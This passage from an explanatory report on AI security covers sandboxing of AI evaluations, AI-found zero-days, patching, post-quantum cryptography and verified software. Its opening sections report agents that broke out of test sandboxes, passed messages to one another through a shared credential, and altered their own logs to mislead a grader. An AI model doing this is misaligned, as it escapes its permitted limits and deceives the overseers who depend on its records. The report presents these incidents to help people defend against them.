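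The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In the September incident, even if the agent had been halted instantly when the person acknowledged the alert, it would still have been online for up to about 19 minutes. That is far better than nearly three hours, but long enough for an agent to copy a password or send out a file. A fast halt limits the damage, but the company still needs isolation to prevent it.

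### Checks before and during a run

The person responsible for a test should check the outside connection from inside the sandbox immediately before every run. Reading the settings isn't enough, because they may not match what the network allows. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to permit only one connection, to the model's API. If a test needs other services, the team should list them and check what each can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed a simple check for direct internet access, because their route to the internet ran through Artifactory.

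Credentials issued for a test should work only for that test and expire when the run ends. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. A team can check for excess access by searching the sandbox for credentials and trying each one on other systems. The keys for the model's own API should stay outside the sandbox.

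The test should also have its own package service, storage and administrators, none of them shared with production. This costs more because the company has to maintain and patch the extra copies. A cheaper compromise is to load the approved packages before the run and then disconnect the package service, but this doesn't suit tests in which the model has to choose its own packages.

Logs need to come from equipment that the model can't control. OpenAI found that some agents tried to alter their own records to mislead the automated grader, though this didn't affect the logs used by OpenAI's monitors. According to Irregular, most monitoring tools raise false alarms during cyber tests because the tests are full of simulated attacks. Monitoring where the traffic goes avoids much of this problem. If a sandbox should have no outside connections, any successful one is a reason to stop the test,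 whether or not it looks like an attack.

The team should practise halting a run, with a harmless program in place of the model, and confirm that every copy has stopped. It should decide in advance who can order a halt. In June the people on call at OpenAI could have asked for a halt but judged it unnecessary, and in September the automatic halt failed. Under OpenAI's August rules, which address the June problem, responders are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

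Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task often look for a solution outside the test environment. It also asks them to state in the prompt which systems the model may attack, and to phrase the limits as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if someone has left the connection open, in which case "you do not have internet access" would be false.

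### When staff use the models

These checks are harder to apply when staff use a model for daily work. A coding agent that repairs a company's software has to read the real code and may need to run it on real machines. The company can still block outgoing connections by default and give the agent only the permissions its task requires.

A company also has to check what its agents do. Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents either in sandboxes or behind classifiers that can block dangerous actions, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. A company should use more than one kind of monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the earlier incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

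## Repairing newly found flaws in software and cryptography

The Artifactory flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet had no patch, because the software's maker didn't know about them. The Linux kernel flaw was already public, so OpenAI had a chance to deal with it, but the agents exploited it first.

### The period of exposure

Most flaws sit in software for some time before anyone notices them. A researcher who finds one normally reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it, writes a patch and tests it. The maker then announces the flaw and the patch together so that customers can install the patch. Installation may happen within hours on a browser that updates itself, but may never happen on a forgotten server.

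Before the patch comes out, customers who know about the flaw can only limit the damage, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Once the patch is out, attackers can use it to locate the flaw and target customers who haven't installed it. Security researchers call the flaw an N-day at this stage, when it is known but not yet widely patched.

How long a company is exposed after a patch is released depends on how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw and how quickly the company installs the patch. Suppose attackers need 10 days to turn a new patch into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and the company needs 14 days to install the patch everywhere. The company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure grows to 13 days. Even if the company then patches twice as fast, in 7 days, it is still exposed for 6 days, more than the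 original 4.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to write, and that researchers had already used older AI models to write some in hours. But many attackers don't need to hurry. The LastPass intruder used a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. A company should therefore track how long its slowest machines take to get a patch, because an average doesn't show them.

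### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples, all since patched. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, on which most AI services depend, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

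Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had similar tools. Some outsiders also gained access through a contractor. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations to the project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

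Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into usable tools and combine these into a complete attack. An outside evaluation, republished in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take professionals days.

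People disagree about how far Mythos went beyond earlier models. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at this than other models.

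Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that the new models' skills followed the existing trend. Researchers had predicted a top score of 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Earlier AI systems had also found zero-days. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 using the models available then, and Google's Big Sleep found about 20. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies support.

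These views conflict less than they seem to. Most of Meserole's evidence is about writing code and finding flaws, while Epoch AI saw the jump in the ability to exploit them. Thousands of zero-days is far more than 15 or 20, but the number also depends on how much computing power a company uses for the search, so we can't tell from it how much better the model is.

Anthropic is no longer the only company with such a model. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

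### Thousands of findings, few repairs

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

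According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and the projects had confirmed patches for 97 of those flaws, or 6%. The Alliance also divides the 97 patches by all 10,000 findings and gets less than 1%. That figure is probably too low, because partners such as Microsoft and Apple can repair their own products without appearing in the open-source count.

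The pace of repairs did not increase much over the summer. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repaired flaws in 113 software projects in Anthropic's public ledger. If the two counts are comparable, the software projects repaired about 30 flaws a month after May. At that rate, the remaining 1,400 or so flaws on the May list would take almost four years to repair, although some will turn out not to need it.

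VulnCheck also found more withdrawn and duplicate reports than repaired flaws, and therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. The withdrawn reports are evidence against that claim, but the duplicates may not be, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Such duplicates are still worrying, because an attacker can probably find a flaw that two defenders found independently.

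Schneier complains that Anthropic gives few details and expects readers to trust it. Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it has instead published hashes of some of its reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that the reports haven't changed. But a hash can't show that a report describes a real flaw, so outsiders have to wait for the patch to check that.

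An AI company that depends on thousands of open-source packages can help maintainers fix flaws by sending a tested patch with each report or by paying for their time. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a hundred machine-written reports without patches may slow them down. The company can also repair its own copies of the most important packages before the official patches arrive, but it has to maintain those copies until then.

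### Whether AI favours defenders

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argues that AI can shift the balance towards defence. It predicts that advanced hacking skill will almost certainly spread around the world, so it opposes restricting the best models to a few partners. It proposes equipping trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting for more powerful tools. This was an implicit criticism of Anthropic's Glasswing, but the two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to which security professionals can apply.

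In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They added that defenders who act decisively can "use the defenders' window to make our digital world much more secure" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*).

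beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises what the letter asks of each group. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher standards for what it buys and builds, including code that AI writes. AI companies should give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, with funding and hands-on help for operators of critical infrastructure.

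Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they gain if customers take the warning seriously. But intelligence agencies, which don't sell such products, gave a similar warning in June. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

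Schneier and VulnCheck's point about repairs, made in criticism of Glasswing, also weakens the letter's case for optimism, because a window helps defenders only if they repair what they find. For example, a product might have 100 serious flaws. If defenders find and repair 10 of them before AI, and attackers independently find 2, attackers can expect to have 1.8 flaws they can use. If defenders find 80 with AI and attackers find 10, attackers can expect to have 2 usable flaws when defenders repair all 80, about the same as before, but 8 when defenders repair only 20.

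These numbers are invented and assume that the two sides search independently. In reality both will tend to find the easiest flaws, which helps defenders who repair quickly. Defenders can also read their own source code and search it before release, and one repair to a shared library protects everyone who installs the update. Attackers, however, may need only one flaw on one neglected machine.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI gives an advantage to whoever can act on a discovery sooner. That should help browser makers, whose updates install automatically. Meserole expects small operators in areas such as water and healthcare to do worse. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of these operators because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, and automation removes that protection. An AI company is somewhere in between, because it has money and good engineers but also depends on thousands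 of outside software packages and runs expensive machines that it doesn't like to interrupt.

### Patches that cause outages

Installing every patch immediately is also dangerous. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI didn't cause its outage. Of these outages, only the NSA's is therefore good evidence that rushed patching can cause harm. Similarly, in June 2025, an automatic update cut OpenAI's servers off from the network.

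The risk adds up over many patches. If a company installs 200 patches a year and each has a 1% chance of disrupting its service (an invented rate), the chance of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The company can reduce the damage by installing each patch on a few machines first. A faulty patch then takes down perhaps 2% of the service instead of all of it, if the fault shows up quickly and the engineers can restore the previous version.

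Installing fixes quickly also weakens the checks on outside software. The waiting period that would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases can't be used when a fix is urgent, and an attacker can label a malicious release as a fix. Before installing an urgent patch, a company should at least confirm through a second channel that the software's maker issued it.

How fast to patch therefore depends on the machine and on what attackers are doing. The table is a rough guide.

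| Situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw, and the machine faces the internet | Patch within hours, or disconnect it |
| A patch is out, and the machine holds weights or powerful credentials | Try the patch on a few machines, then install it everywhere within a day or two |
| An attacker could reach the flaw only from inside a well-separated network | Follow the normal schedule, with a firm final date |
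| No patch exists | Switch off the feature or block the route to it, and watch for signs of use |

To use such a guide, the company needs an up-to-date inventory and some spare machines. A cluster that always runs at full capacity has no idle time for a restart, so its operators will be tempted to put off each patch until the training run ends.

### What AI systems use cryptography for

Cryptographic flaws can be much harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. If a program uses a sound algorithm incorrectly, its maker can correct the program. But if the algorithm itself is mathematically weak, every product that uses it has the same weakness, and each product's maker has to replace it. Two computers also have to support the same replacement before they can use it to communicate.

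AI systems use three main types of cryptography. In *symmetric encryption*, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. *Key establishment* lets two computers with no previous contact agree on such a key over a public network. Software makers sign their releases with the third type, *digital signatures*. Key establishment and signatures are public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve.

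| Use in an AI system | Type of cryptography | What an attacker who broke it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to users and between data centres | Key establishment, then symmetric encryption | Read conversations, research or weights in transit |
| Hardware login keys and server certificates | Signatures | Impersonate an employee or a server |
| Signed code and updates | Signatures | Pass off malicious software as genuine |
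| Attestation | Signatures, with a key that is often inside a chip | Claim that a machine runs approved code when it doesn't |
| Stored weights | Symmetric encryption, sometimes with public-key protection for the key | Read a copy of the encrypted files |

Several of the layers that RAND wants to be independent may therefore rely on the same signature algorithm. An attacker who could forge that algorithm's signatures might get past the login, the software check and the attestation all at once.

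### The weaknesses found in 2026

AI systems began to produce serious results against cryptography in 2026. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview published two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other is a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A commenter quoted by Willison (2026) welcomed the timing, because the world was already replacing its public-key cryptography and AI could test the new algorithms before everyone relied on them.

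Two of the main replacement standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method in this research poses no practical threat, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards" over the long run.

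Two days later, three US government bodies, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new algorithms (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

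Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that the government did not mean the lattice research, contrary to what many readers had assumed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He expected the discovery to remain a national security matter rather than something criminals could use, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

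Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

The companies have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several algorithms that were never approved for national security systems. Matishak and Martin stress that the agency doesn't describe these algorithms as broken or weakened, so the list is not a reliable clue to what the companies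 found.

Outsiders therefore can't check how serious the weaknesses are. The British confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, although the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Secrecy gives defenders time but prevents them from working out which of their systems are most at risk. It also may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. A company that protects model weights from states should plan as if a capable state could make the same discovery.

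### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. Developers designed it because a large quantum computer could break today's common public-key algorithms. No such computer exists yet, and some organisations used that as a reason to wait. Whitehouse argues that the December discovery ends this excuse, since the deadlines "aren't optional".

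Several organisations have set dates for the change.

| Who | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| US government's high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US national security systems | New commercial products must support it from 2027, and systems that can't must go by 2030 |
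| Britain | The highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish "several years out". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, sets the dates for the government's high-value systems. It also calls for a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. These contractors could include AI companies that sell to federal agencies.

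An inventory of the public-key algorithms in use comes first and may take longest. Otto lists it among the NSA's immediate steps, along with renewing the systems that issue certificates and moving web connections to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects them. An AI company has to check its own code, outside packages, backups, login keys and chips, and ask the suppliers of its hosted services. A software bill of materials helps only if it lists the algorithms each component uses, and it usually doesn't. The White House has told CISA to publish minimum contents for a cryptographic bill of materials by March 2027.

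An inventory built from source code can also be misleading, since a program may support a new algorithm and never use it. The company should record which algorithm its connections actually use. A service hasn't finished migrating while it still accepts the old algorithms from customers who haven't updated their software.

The reason to replace key establishment early is that a later patch can't protect traffic an attacker has already copied. An attacker can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it after finding a way to break the encryption. NSA (2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and says that adversaries are already doing it.

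The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a company is migrating early enough. The test adds the years the data must stay secret to the years the migration will take. If the total is more than the years until attackers can break the encryption, the company is too late to protect some of its data. Suppose research plans must stay secret for 5 years, the migration takes 2 years and attackers can break the old encryption after 6. Plans sent during the second year of the migration will then become readable before their 5 years are over. Finishing the migration within a year would avoid this.

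Nobody knows the last of these numbers, and the December findings make it even less certain, but the test still helps to decide what to move first. Users' medical or legal conversations may be sensitive for decades. Model weights lose much of their value as better models appear, so a copy may be worth little if an attacker can't read it until 2035, but it could be worth a great deal if the attacker can read it next year. Connections that carry weights between data centres should therefore also be among the first to move, and there are few enough of them that a company can change them quickly.

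Forged signatures usually can't do harm retroactively. For example, someone who learns to forge a login in 2032 can't use it to access a system in 2027. This is probably why the White House allows an extra year for signatures.

### Signatures fixed in hardware

Hardware is the exception, because a chip or server often checks the signature on its firmware at startup with a key or algorithm that its maker built in permanently. This prevents an attacker from changing the key or algorithm, but it also prevents the owner from doing so. The NSA uses the phrase "trust now, exploit later" for the danger that a device will go on trusting a signature algorithm after someone has learned to forge its signatures. The attacker could then install malicious firmware that the device accepts as genuine, and any attestation from that device would be worthless.

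An accelerator bought in 2027 may still be running in 2032. The NSA warns that buying hardware without post-quantum support can lead to lasting vulnerabilities and costly replacement. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An AI company should therefore ask its chip and server suppliers now which algorithm each device uses to check signatures at start-up, and whether an update can change it. Support for new algorithms in the operating system doesn't guarantee that the start-up check can be updated.

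Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2027 targets cover their "own systems", so it is unclear how the companies will treat rented chips and suppliers' firmware. A company can't replace a whole data centre in six months, but it can list the devices it can't update, keep the most sensitive work off them, limit who can send them firmware, and set a date to retire each one.

The new algorithms will need replacing one day too, perhaps sooner than their designers hoped, given Anthropic's doubts about lattices. For now, switching to them is still an easy choice, because the old algorithms may already have a serious weakness. Many services also combine an old and a new method of key establishment, so that an attacker has to break both. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, advises organisations to make the ability to swap algorithms part of the migration. A company can test this ability by changing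 the algorithm in a copy of one important service and timing how long it takes to get everything working again. If it takes months, the company should find out why before an attack forces it to make the same change.

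## Building a smaller and more reliable software base

A patch fixes one flaw but doesn't prevent the same mistake elsewhere. For example, adding a missing check on the length of an input to one function doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting the check in another. Developers can instead build software so that this kind of mistake can't occur or can't do much harm. This also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which matters more now that AI finds flaws faster than people repair them.

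Most real products need both approaches. Google has greatly reduced one class of flaw in its Android operating system by changing the language its programmers use. But an update in December 2026 still repaired 85 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Two of them could have let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

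### Removing code

Removing code from a system also removes any flaws in that code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb that mainstream operating systems have one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. These systems have tens of millions of lines, and at that rate every 10 million would contain 10,000 to 30,000 bugs. Attackers can't use most of them, but Linux still has about ten critical exploits a year.

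One way to shrink the code that security depends on most is to use a microkernel. In a conventional system such as Linux, drivers, file systems and network software all run inside the kernel with full control of the machine. A microkernel keeps only the code that needs that control and runs the rest as ordinary programs, isolated from one another. Heiser estimates that a microkernel is about a thousandth the size of a conventional kernel.

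Drivers can also be made smaller. LionsOS, an operating system from Heiser's university, UNSW Sydney, has a 569-line driver for one network chip, written by a second-year student. The Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775 lines. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the short driver would take about 3 hours and the long one 24. Ten million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

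LionsOS is so small partly because its designers fix the rules for sharing memory, processor time and network capacity for one particular use, which makes it less flexible. An AI company could make a similar trade with its serving software, which typically supports many kinds of model and chip. A company that runs one model on one type of chip could delete the code for the others, along with any debugging pages and file formats it doesn't use. It would then have to maintain its own version and add every later fix from the original, so this makes most sense for software that can read the weights.

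### Languages that prevent memory errors

A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. A memory error happens when the program reads or writes outside a block, or uses a block after releasing it. An attacker who can make the program write to the wrong memory may be able to change what it does next. In C and C++, the usual languages for operating systems and drivers, programmers are largely responsible for avoiding these errors.

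Memory-safe languages take over that job. Python and Java check each access while the program runs and release memory automatically, which slows the program. Rust's compiler does much of this work before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and at any time either several parts of the program can borrow it to read it or one part can borrow it to change it. The compiler rejects any program that could use data after its owner has released it. Rust still checks positions in a list at run time and stops the program if one is out of range. An attack that would take over a C program may therefore only crash a Rust one.

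Android provides the best evidence that this works at scale. It had 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Memory flaws fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they dropped below 20% in 2025. The falling count is stronger evidence than the falling share, because the share could also fall if other flaws became more common.

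Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also reports that Google has found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and researchers have had many more years to search the older code. But even if Google had missed four more flaws in the Rust code, the rate would be one per million lines, about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

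That one flaw was possible because Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", for instance to control hardware, and the compiler can't check everything in those sections. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google caught the flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned any attempt to exploit it into a crash.

Google says the switch to Rust has also saved time. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers have to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google got these results mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most old code alone, which is much less work than rewriting an operating system. An AI company could start the same way, then move on to software that opens files from outsiders. Lai and Spring recommend memory-safe languages for programs that process model files.

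These languages don't prevent other mistakes. Both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, a Python package, still worked because they relied on stolen credentials. A memory-safe program can also compute the wrong answer. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, found such an error, which the Rust compiler does not check for, in code for the post-quantum algorithm FrodoKEM. A function meant to check whether two lists were equal shifted a number by 8 binary places instead of 16, so it gave the wrong result for some lists that differed.

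### Proving that code meets its specification

Ho and colleagues found that error through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. Their specification for one small function is that, given any whole number below 6,658, it returns the remainder after division by 3,329 and never fails. A tester could try all 6,658 inputs, but a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸, and only a proof can cover them all. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

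The best-known verified operating system kernel is seL4, a microkernel that now has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The original proof showed that its C code correctly implements its specification. Later proofs showed that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that on some processors the compiled binary matches the C code. This last proof removes the need to trust the compiler that built the kernel, the weakness Thompson described in 1984.

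The proofs rule out whole classes of attack on the kernel. An attacker can't overflow its memory, make it crash or redirect it to other code, as long as the assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
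- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or don't misbehave.
- For the confidentiality proof, secrets leak only through channels that the hardware model includes. This leaves out timing, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

Heiser adds that the proofs cover only one processor core so far. Work on several cores is in progress.

According to Heiser, the first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. That is fewer than 800 lines of verified code per person-year. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years because it also counts design, programming and new tools.

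The effort needed to formally verify a program grows faster than the program's size. Heiser cites research in which the effort grew with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would need about 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing a program into separate modules helps only if the modules depend little on one another. This growth in effort is the basis of the old objection that formal verification was practical for little besides a small kernel that many products could share.

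### A helicopter under attack

Engineers can benefit from a verified kernel without verifying the whole system. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its HACMS programme, whose main demonstration was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. The programme also used autonomous trucks, a ground robot and a small drone.

In 2013, before the redesign, professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they liked. In February 2017 it flew again with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter kept flying safely. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and DARPA's team had given them full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera.

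*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the redesign in four steps, most of which Boeing's own engineers carried out:

1. They moved the existing Linux software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They divided the software among several isolated parts with only a few narrow connections between them.
3. They rewrote the most important parts as small separate programs, mostly in a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software on Linux.
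4. They assessed what an attacker could do from each part. Someone who controlled the camera software could send false data to the mission software, which checked all the data it received.

The trial is unusually good evidence because the attackers were skilled and started with access inside the system. The engineers could protect the helicopter by separating its parts because flying safely didn't depend on the camera. Isolating a large, complicated component achieves much less when a security goal depends on how that component behaves.

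### Programs that can use only what they are given

Isolated parts still need to share some things, and seL4 controls this sharing with capabilities. A capability is a protected reference to one thing, such as a piece of memory or a communication channel, with permission to use it in certain ways. A program can use only the things it holds capabilities for. It can pass on a capability with the same or fewer rights, and whoever granted the capability can take it back.

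Ordinary operating systems instead usually keep a list of the users who may open each file, and a program normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it. A spelling checker can therefore read its user's private keys, although it has no need to.

This also makes it possible to trick a program into misusing its rights, a problem known as the confused deputy. Suppose a reporting tool is allowed to read every file on a server, and a customer can ask it to summarise a file by name. If the customer names the file that holds the weights, the tool can open it, even though the customer can't. With capabilities, the customer would have to supply a capability for the file with the request, which the customer doesn't have.

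AI agents have the same problem because they often act on text written by strangers while using their owner's rights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked better permission systems for agents third among the most important AI security projects. An agent that repairs one program could receive a capability for that program's code and nothing else. A malicious instruction in the code could still make the agent damage the program, but not read the company's email.

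Capabilities are hard to add to existing software, which usually expects to open any file by name. They are also easy to misconfigure, because even a system the size of the helicopter's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The HACMS engineers therefore described the system's parts and connections in a short plan, and a tool generated the detailed settings and a proof that they matched the plan.

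### Proofs written by AI

AI has recently made proofs take much less work. In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that a model with only 7 billion parameters could prove 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. A company can run a model this small on its own machines, without sending confidential code to anyone.

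Larger general-purpose models soon did far better. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, and also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. But human experts had already written the Iris lemmas and shown that they were true. Someone who verifies a new program has to work out what to prove, and the first statement they try to prove may be false.

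Two projects published in September did start with unproved code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching at MIT. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and, unlike the verified version of seL4, runs on several cores at once. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. They found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. The proof covers the compiled binary, so the compiler is again outside the trusted computing base.

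The subscription cost is less than 50 cents per line, but that excludes the time of two leading experts, who wrote 6,058 prompts and designed the overall approach. Even if both worked on nothing else, they spent roughly half a person-year in total, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's first proof. The two proofs cover different properties, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much less labor verification now takes.

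Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust for the library, some already in use and some experimental, including the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They estimate that verifying code from scratch costs a few dollars per line, or tens of thousands of dollars for all 16,700 lines. One part of ML-KEM originally took them about six months. Adding another algorithm, including writing the code, now takes about a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review.

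AI also wrote some of the code in this project, including the Rust version of ML-DSA, which an agent produced from the published standard and Microsoft's existing C code. This version checks signatures more than twice as fast as the C version. But translation can introduce new errors. When Microsoft moved its SHA-3 hash function to Rust, the new version sometimes wrote part of its output in the wrong place. Both the proof and a separate test that compared the outputs of different versions exposed this error. A company that translates old code should at least run a comparison test, which is much easier than a proof.

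*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. Working alone with AI agents for five weeks, Hickey went from application software through a verified compiler to a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture, though submission doesn't show that the finished chip works. He argues that verification now saves work instead of adding it, because a proof checker lets one person supervise far more AI work than they could read. This argument is persuasive for code that AI writes quickly and nobody has time to review.

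### What becomes of the cost objection

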